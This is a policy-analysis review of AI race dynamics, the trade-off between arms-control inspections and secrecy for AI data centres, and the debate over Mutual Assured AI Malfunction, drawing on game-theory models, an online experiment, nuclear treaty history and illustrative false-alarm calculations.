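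In the example with two teams, the promise would reduce enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28. A leader with a distant rival would become completely safe, but a leader with a close rival would raise its safety only from 0.1 to 0.18. The promise therefore helps least when the race is close, which is also when publicity does the most harm. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would seldom want to abandon the promise after learning each other's capabilities. Its main weakness is enforcement, because a firm that had built transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

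In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, openness about capability could only help, largely because a firm can act on what it sees before the race is over. A firm that falls behind still races to catch up, but this adds no danger until it passes the leader, because the model's hazard depends only on the most advanced system.

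### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Choosing Safe moved the company forward 1 step and earned the player 1 unit if the rival also chose Safe, or 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 units if the rival chose Safe, or 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. When it ended, the company in front won 100 units, worth £2,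 or the two companies shared the prize if they were level.

The winner could also lose all its earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. Each member of a pair could expect about 59 units if both always chose Safe. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent.

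| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

People chose Unsafe practically as often when the risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would choose it less often at 90. A group with a 10 per cent risk, added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more than the other two (by about a third of a standard deviation). People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

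The researchers then explored other possible explanations for the results, and the clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step that a participant was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. But this estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out what the participant did in the first round. In a simpler version that ignores what both players chose in the previous round, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly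 more often, though this could also be chance. The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because choosing Unsafe itself puts a player ahead.

All players in the experiment could see their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. No group played without this information, so it is unclear whether seeing it made people more reckless or more careful, and the experiment provides only indirect evidence about monitoring. If people copy what they see, monitoring could spread either recklessness or caution from one developer to another. The results suggest that a rival's conduct influences people more reliably than its position does. If real developers behave similarly, reporting whether a rival had completed its safety tests might do more good than ranking developers by the quality of their models.

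The game's results may not apply to a real AI race for other reasons too. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the disaster in the theoretical models hurts everyone. The losing company faced no setback, so falling behind protected it. Online participants playing for a few pounds have little in common with a government or a company's board.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models in place of people. The models differed widely in how they reacted to being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules but tracked the state of the race poorly, and relabelling the two choices could change how they played. Simulations with language models therefore can't yet fill the gaps in the human evidence.

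### Evidence from real races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four historical cases, including the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and put little emphasis on speed. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit about four months after Sputnik. The case is fairly good evidence that public news of a close rival can speed up a programme, though it doesn't show how far engineers reduced their precautions.

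South Africa took the opposite approach and developed nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and its rivals did not start a race in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case where secrecy kept the peace. Secrecy also had a drawback, since the United States had stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because it refused to let inspectors into its reactors.

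Their third case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that countries far behind the nuclear powers can see that racing would be futile. The inspections and civilian technology that came with the treaty could also explain why these countries held back.

The fourth is the supposed missile gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how many long-range missiles his country was making, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

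Yet the United States kept building after learning that it was ten times better armed than the Soviet Union, and it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Its wide lead did not have the calming effect that the model predicts, though factories and contracts may have been hard to stop, and competing over the number of missiles is different from racing to invent one. The Manhattan Project is a similar case. Fear of a German bomb helped to start it, but Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, observed that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

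These cases suggest that alarming news speeds up a race more reliably than reassuring news slows it down. Four examples that researchers chose to illustrate a theory can't establish this, and none of them involves AI. A direct test would compare how long AI companies spent on safety testing before and after a rival announced a breakthrough. Neither Emery-Xu and colleagues nor Fernández Domingos and Han collected such data.

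## How inspections expose secrets

Credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the American build-up of the late 1950s, but Khrushchev had good reason to withhold it. Inspectors who found only a few missiles would have told Washington how weak he was and where the missiles were. A government that opens its AI data centres to a rival takes a similar risk, because an inspection that proves it is keeping a promise may also help the rival overtake it.

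### The two limits on access

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could both gain by stopping and sharing the savings. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for their failure to do so, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States refuse because those inspectors would also learn things that help in a war or an arms race.

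In their model, one state can arm secretly while the other watches and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned.

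With the notation slightly simplified, the transparency requirement is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of catching a secret programme in any one round, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that round, and k is the programme's cost. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, and G is what a cheating state gains if its programme succeeds. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next round. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

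Take an invented case in which two states have 10 units of value to share. An arms race would leave the watching state with 4.5 and the other with 3.5, so a deal saves 2. A secret programme costs 0.1 a round, has a 30 per cent chance of success each round, and would raise the cheat's share from 3.5 to 8. With δ at 0.9, monitoring must have at least a 46 per cent chance of catching the programme in each round. If satellites and spies provide only a 10 per cent chance, the watching state needs inspections. This table shows what happens if each further 10 percentage points of detection also shifts some value in any later conflict from the inspected state to the watching one:

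| Value shifted per 10 points | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 55% | 86% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 72% | 48% | No |

The least detection needed rises because a state that inspections have weakened gains more from arming.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal only whether each side is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is a good theoretical reason to invest in tools that protect secrets. But in their model, arming is pure waste, whereas AI development also produces things people want to buy. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they leave out limits that would also restrict civilian activity.

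### Technologies that are easy or hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when it is widely used.

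Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, and found this pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, recent drones: almost no deals |

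Researchers use the term "dead zone" for cases where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other secrets. Anti-satellite weapons are an example. The United States and the Soviet Union held three failed rounds of talks on limiting them between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but the Reagan administration feared that they would expose other military and commercial secrets.

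Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear sites are mostly separate from other military and industrial work, so an inspector with full access learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

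The pattern is suggestive, but only five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves.

### Where AI data centres belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to fail because military AI will be widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Their argument is about military AI in general, where the signs of a system's purpose lie in its software. Inspectors need less information to enforce a rule on training compute. The declaration rule covers any run above 10^25 operations, so they don't need to know whether a model is for medicine or for war. A treaty that banned particular military uses would still require them to determine a model's purpose.

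Integration is the greater difficulty because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors there could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its work. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, which would give them some of the isolation of nuclear plants. On Vaynman and Volpe's scale, a site that only trains large models would be fairly close to nuclear material, while a commercial cloud that also runs military work would be in the dead zone.

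### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, who is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that secrecy and doubt can feed each other:

1. A government fears that inspections will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. With less access, inspectors leave more doubt about compliance.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspections, and the fear grows.

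Iraq in the 1990s is strong evidence that governments restrict inspectors' access when they fear what inspections could expose. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Saddam Hussein's government had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The office in charge of hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam's officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

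Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt and grew more doubtful. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq had hidden them so well before that the agencies gave little weight to the lack of evidence. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off the US and Iraq could have made a deal and avoided the 2003 war. That goes further than the evidence, because a government already trying to organise Saddam's overthrow might not have settled for his disarmament.

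Technical evidence also suggests that restricted access leaves doubt. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that an inspector who reads a computer's power use and checks only the numerical precision of the declared calculations is left with wide uncertainty about how much hidden work could go undetected. The inspector could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the declared work on other hardware, but the owner would then have to hand that work over.

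Some limits can be verified with little access, however. The great powers built their battleships over several years, mostly in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 included no inspections. But Britain opposed inspections of its wider defences. The Admiralty's stocks of war material had fallen so low that it relied on other countries not knowing, and the First Lord worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

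### How much proof is enough

Daley supports the claim that doubt leads to higher demands with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so more inspections would have given more certainty but also more chances to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. There were other disagreements too, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks.

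Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on the geology, the cavity's construction and the other traces the explosion left. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, concludes that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political settlement within limits set by science. He expects similar disputes over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

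Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because monitoring strong enough to satisfy them would expose too much. This implies that less revealing tools would win over some hawks, but the later history of the test ban is evidence against relying on that. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing monitoring methods, and a network of about 300 sensor stations now checks for explosions. Yet *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the comprehensive ban of 1996 was still not in force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so.

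Governments can also come to demand less access and fear inspections less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors enforcing a ban on medium-range missiles be allowed to visit any missile-related site at any time. American policymakers then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories, and by 1986 they were considering more limited visits. Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. In 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which relied on restricted inspections.

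Daley has identified a real danger, but his loop runs out of control only if each turn adds at least as much fear as the one before. If each turn added half as much, the total would level off at twice the first amount. Daley doesn't estimate the rate, but he gives a reason why AI might raise it. Analytical systems that help inspectors find a hidden training run also help them draw conclusions from harmless-looking records. Analysts could combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, or store them until better systems can extract more.

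More frequent reports also reveal more. If the invented data centre with 10,000 chips reports its use every 90 days, a rival learns one set of totals each time. Daily reports would shorten the detection lag, which usually helps in the race models, but they could also show the rival when the owner moved chips from customer service to training and how often a training run stopped early.

### Separating the answer from the secret

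Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means that inspectors can separate the answer about compliance from the other information in a monitoring channel. The inspected side must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore secrets.

Arms control offers some physical examples. For the INF Treaty, American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes other INF equipment that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another with agreed sensors of limited resolution. The country below can inspect the aircraft first or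 insist on supplying its own, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

These methods depend on physical differences that both sides can measure. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will cause harm. A rule about compute requires a simpler measurement, but inspectors can't see a calculation from outside, so they have to work it out from records that contain many secrets.

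Daley mentions recent experiments on minimal disclosure, which measured how well software can limit what an inspection reveals and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He accepts that they do not show filtering would work for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that confines users' data to a protected computer by default. Before any information derived from the data leaves, the system records its exact contents, recipient and stated reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can read. In a test of AI agents on an Nvidia H100 chip, this made tasks take only about 0.5 per cent longer. A treaty could give the owner of a data centre a similar log of everything the inspectors' equipment sends out. But Shiina and colleagues designed their system to protect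 customers of AI services, which is easier than resisting a state with physical access to the hardware. A log also can't show the owner what a rival might infer from a permitted message.

Other results suggest that privacy, speed and certainty are hard to combine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a lightweight way to prove that a model computed an answer correctly, but the method discloses some values that reveal information about the model. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether a check can be both private and much faster than the original computation. It cites an existing theoretical result that limits such fast checks for computations that query an outside source of answers, even when privacy isn't required.

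It is also much easier to show that a channel leaks than that it doesn't. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) sets out this difference for AI models that hold secrets. One prompt that extracts a secret proves that the model leaks, whereas a certificate of safety has to show that the chance of a leak is below a set limit for every prompt in an agreed range. If testers try 1,000 random queries out of a million and find no leak, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3,000 of the million would leak. A rival wouldn't choose its queries at random, and could combine the answers with other intelligence.

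Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and expects new tools to make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The low overhead of Shiina and colleagues' log partly supports this, but nobody has yet shown it for a whole data centre.

Rivals could work together to find out how much inspections expose. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear monitoring in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped their negotiations. Daley wants joint tests with agreed assumptions about the attacker, independent repetition and published ranges of uncertainty. This would make it harder for opponents of an agreement to raise a new technical objection whenever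 one came close.

### What the nuclear record shows

Baker, who later led the RAND paper on six layers of verification, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. There were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them.

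This is encouraging, but there were too few attempts to show that the detection rate is high. If there had been three, a system with a 50 per cent chance of catching each one would still have had a one in eight chance of catching them all. The count would also leave out any violation that nobody discovered.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with a weaker inspection system, which concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Each programme that the agency missed was either exposed by other sources or abandoned before it produced a weapon. After Iraq, governments gave the agency much stronger powers. This suggests that governments might need a shock before they give AI inspectors the power to look for undeclared data centres.

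States have accepted considerable exposure under nuclear agreements. Nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. The strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Experience with limited inspections seems to have made stronger ones easier to accept, which is the reverse of Daley's loop.

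Baker concludes that verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as difficult as nuclear verification if engineers first develop affordable and secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the work done on them. This conflicts less with Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism than it seems to, because Baker considers only industrial-scale training on specialised chips and assumes tools that did not exist in 2023 and are still at an early stage.

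The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of what can happen without such tools. It has no standing inspection system. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a factory that uses one may contain valuable trade secrets. Negotiations to add inspections failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on biological defence and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as the only agreement in the dead zone, and a flawed one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided some of the problem by banning only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is easier to observe than their development. A similar rule for AI would be less intrusive, but inspectors could respond only after somebody had used the technology.

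### Who inspects, and who can object

An independent inspectorate that reported only whether a state complied could in principle avoid the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties agreed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

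If the United States and China followed the usual pattern for two-state treaties, they would send their own officials into each other's data centres, so secrets could pass directly to a rival. An independent body would reduce this risk, though the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq shows that a state can infiltrate one. Staffing it might also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who left for an AI company would take some knowledge of its competitors with them.

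Participants in an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements by access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the power to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse did not keep pace. Agreements with many members tended to offer more consultation and weaker powers of inspection. The participants did the coding quickly, and they recorded whether a power exists on paper, not who can use it. If the pattern is right, states have often had to reveal more without gaining much power to challenge inspectors' findings. An AI agreement without that power would give wary governments another reason to keep inspectors out.

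### Whether verification caused the restraint

States combined restraint with verification in the INF Treaty, the later limits on long-range missiles and the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. But states accept inspections most readily when they already want an agreement and have little to hide. Their motives might therefore have led to the restraint, and verification might have been a condition they were willing to meet.

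Comparing similar negotiations helps only a little. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side monitor the other on its own. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that military missiles had begun to look different from space rockets, and they mention that the two arsenals had also become more equal. The redesigned inspections for the INF Treaty arrived at about the same time as a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

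Governments also sign treaties for more than one reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so talks don't prove that states have become more cooperative. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before its verification can matter. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) claims that meaningful arms control is impossible for the United States because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order. But the Soviet Union also opposed that order, and it still signed and mostly kept several agreements.

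Good monitoring has not been enough to preserve treaties. The naval limits collapsed in the 1930s after political changes in Germany and Japan, even though countries could still count each other's battleships. The INF Treaty has also ended, and the United States and Russia have both left the Open Skies Treaty, which remains in force among its other members. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors had visited missile bases under that treaty for years, but their access depended on Russia's continued consent.

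## How visible projects affect the danger of sabotage

The United States and the Soviet Union could risk telling each other where they based their nuclear weapons partly because neither could destroy all of the other's in one attack. AI data centres have no such protection of their own. A rival that knows which building houses the most worrying project could try to disable it, and might expect to avoid a war by doing so quietly.

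### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this threat to keep the peace. Their name for the idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction, the situation in which a nuclear attack by either side would bring a devastating reply. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
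2. Its rivals foresee this and watch its AI projects closely.
3. If a project seems likely to succeed, a rival disables it. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing the data centre.
4. Each state expects this response, so none makes the attempt.

Preventive sabotage means disabling a project before it has done any harm. A state that relies on it has to recognise a danger while its rival is still building it. Such a state depends much more on what it can see than one that threatens nuclear retaliation, which only has to notice that an enemy has attacked it.

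In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are both visible and fragile. The data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The victim doesn't have to know who attacked it, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent. They also advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation.

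MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such schemes assume there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. There may be no obvious place to draw that line. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme, because what matters is the gap between their capabilities. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. To enforce that line, a rival would need to know what work the chips are doing and how much of it people still direct.

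### What a clearer view can do

Good information could prevent some attacks. If China buys many chips to offer cloud services across the country, American analysts may mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. Inspectors could remove the reason for alarm by confirming that the chips were serving customers. Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable.

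Accurate information can also be alarming. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list three doubts that might keep an adversary of the United States from launching a preventive war. The adversary may doubt that AI can give any state overwhelming power, that the United States is on track to get such power, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Monitoring could remove the second doubt by showing that an American project was far ahead. It would do much less to settle the third, because no one can tell from a computer log how a future president will behave. As Patell and Guest point out, even a state that sincerely intends restraint today may change its mind once it has the power.

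A report can also create a deadline. If analysts conclude that a rival will automate its AI research in six months, leaders who would otherwise have waited for more evidence may feel they have to act before then, for fear that a successful project could soon defend itself against any attack.

Then there is the information that helps an attacker succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike works, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. The attack is worthwhile if the benefit of success is greater than

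V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, the benefit has to exceed 102 if the strike has a 50 per cent chance of working, but only about 12 if the chance is 90 per cent. The same reasoning applies to sabotage, and what inspectors learn about a site's layout, power supply and backups could raise π, the chance of success, a good deal. The formula assumes that a successful attacker suffers no retaliation, which is doubtful when the victim has nuclear weapons.

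In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND concludes that a state can't be both as protected as possible, to deter an attack, and as vulnerable as possible, to reassure a rival. Transparency may reduce suspicion but also make an attack easier. He also points out that China's leaders may not want to attack American projects, because they could let the Americans go first, steal the results and try to put them to better use. To such a state, the secrets exposed by an inspection would be more useful than the targets it reveals.

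### Four problems with watching a rival

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't watch each other well enough for MAIM to be stable. Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM, is the magazine's editor-in-chief.

The first problem Arnold raises is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to also track algorithms, model designs, efficient use of data, talent and energy. This would help, but much of that information is inside the laboratories, so collecting it would take more spying or more intrusive inspections.

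He also worries that if a breakthrough leads to superintelligence within days, a rival may find out too late to respond. David Abecassis has raised a similar objection, with a range of days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. These are all forecasts, but leaders who fear the shorter period may decide to strike early even if the longer one is correct.

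The third difficulty is that the work is spread out. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. China's agencies probably had the easier task, because American companies guarded their work poorly and the Chinese government can monitor people within China with few restrictions. One side may therefore see much more than the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI tools could eventually help with verification if development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools may arrive too late.

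Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent sent to measure a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government cannot tell which the agent came to do. Governments may also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. Agreed inspections would have an advantage over spying, since the host would at least know who is visiting and what they are allowed to collect.

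### A false alarm, worked through

Arnold fears that a false alarm about a harmless project (a false positive) could lead to an unprovoked attack, and that a dangerous project could go unnoticed (a false negative).

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project is dangerous. Its monitoring system raises an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous projects and for 10 per cent of harmless ones. This table shows what would happen in 10,000 such cases, and how the results would change if the false-positive rate were 1 per cent:

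| | 10% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects that cause an alarm | 450 | 450 |
| Dangerous projects that the system misses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless projects that cause an alarm | 950 | 95 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 32% | 83% |

The first system seems fairly accurate, but two out of three of its alarms are false because harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones. The government's conclusion also depends on how worried it was beforehand. If it had put the danger at 20 per cent instead of 5, an alarm would leave it 69 per cent sure. A government that is already frightened may therefore attack on evidence it would otherwise reject.

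The effect of better accuracy depends on when the government is willing to attack. If it attacks after every alarm, the second system cuts the number of mistaken attacks from 950 to 95. If it attacks only when a project is more likely than not to be dangerous, it never attacks with the first system, because an alarm leaves it only 32 per cent sure. With the second system it attacks 545 times, 95 of them by mistake, so better monitoring increases attacks on both dangerous and harmless projects.

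The number of attacks could still fall if rivals know how good the system is and abandon dangerous projects. Accuracy helps here too, because it makes restraint safer, and a state that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Suppose the system checks a harmless project every month and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72 per cent with the first system and 11 per cent with the second.

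Governments might also get better results by checking alarms before acting on them. If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates as the first system also found a danger, the chance that the danger was real would rise from 32 to 81 per cent, almost as good as a single check with one-tenth as many false positives. A second inspection takes time, though, and may not be independent if it relies on the same informant or the same misleading power readings as the first system.

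### The argument over stability

In March 2025, Michael Mazarr and other RAND researchers objected to MAIM, a subject he returns to in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. They warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

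Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss red lines in advance, begin with mild interference and escalate only if the rival carries on. Even if the rival didn't stop, it would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show its intentions.

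They are right that the information problem exists anyway. But a government that has announced a policy of sabotage, prepared the attacks and promised to respond to certain signs may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by pointing out that American threats seem to have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid without specifying exactly what would trigger a response. But everyone would notice a power outage, whereas a company could automate its research without any outward sign.

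Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive as a single leap. He expects many small and uneven advances, none of which would let one country dominate the other. He therefore wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies and infrastructure more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, hoping to deter conflict without slowing American progress.

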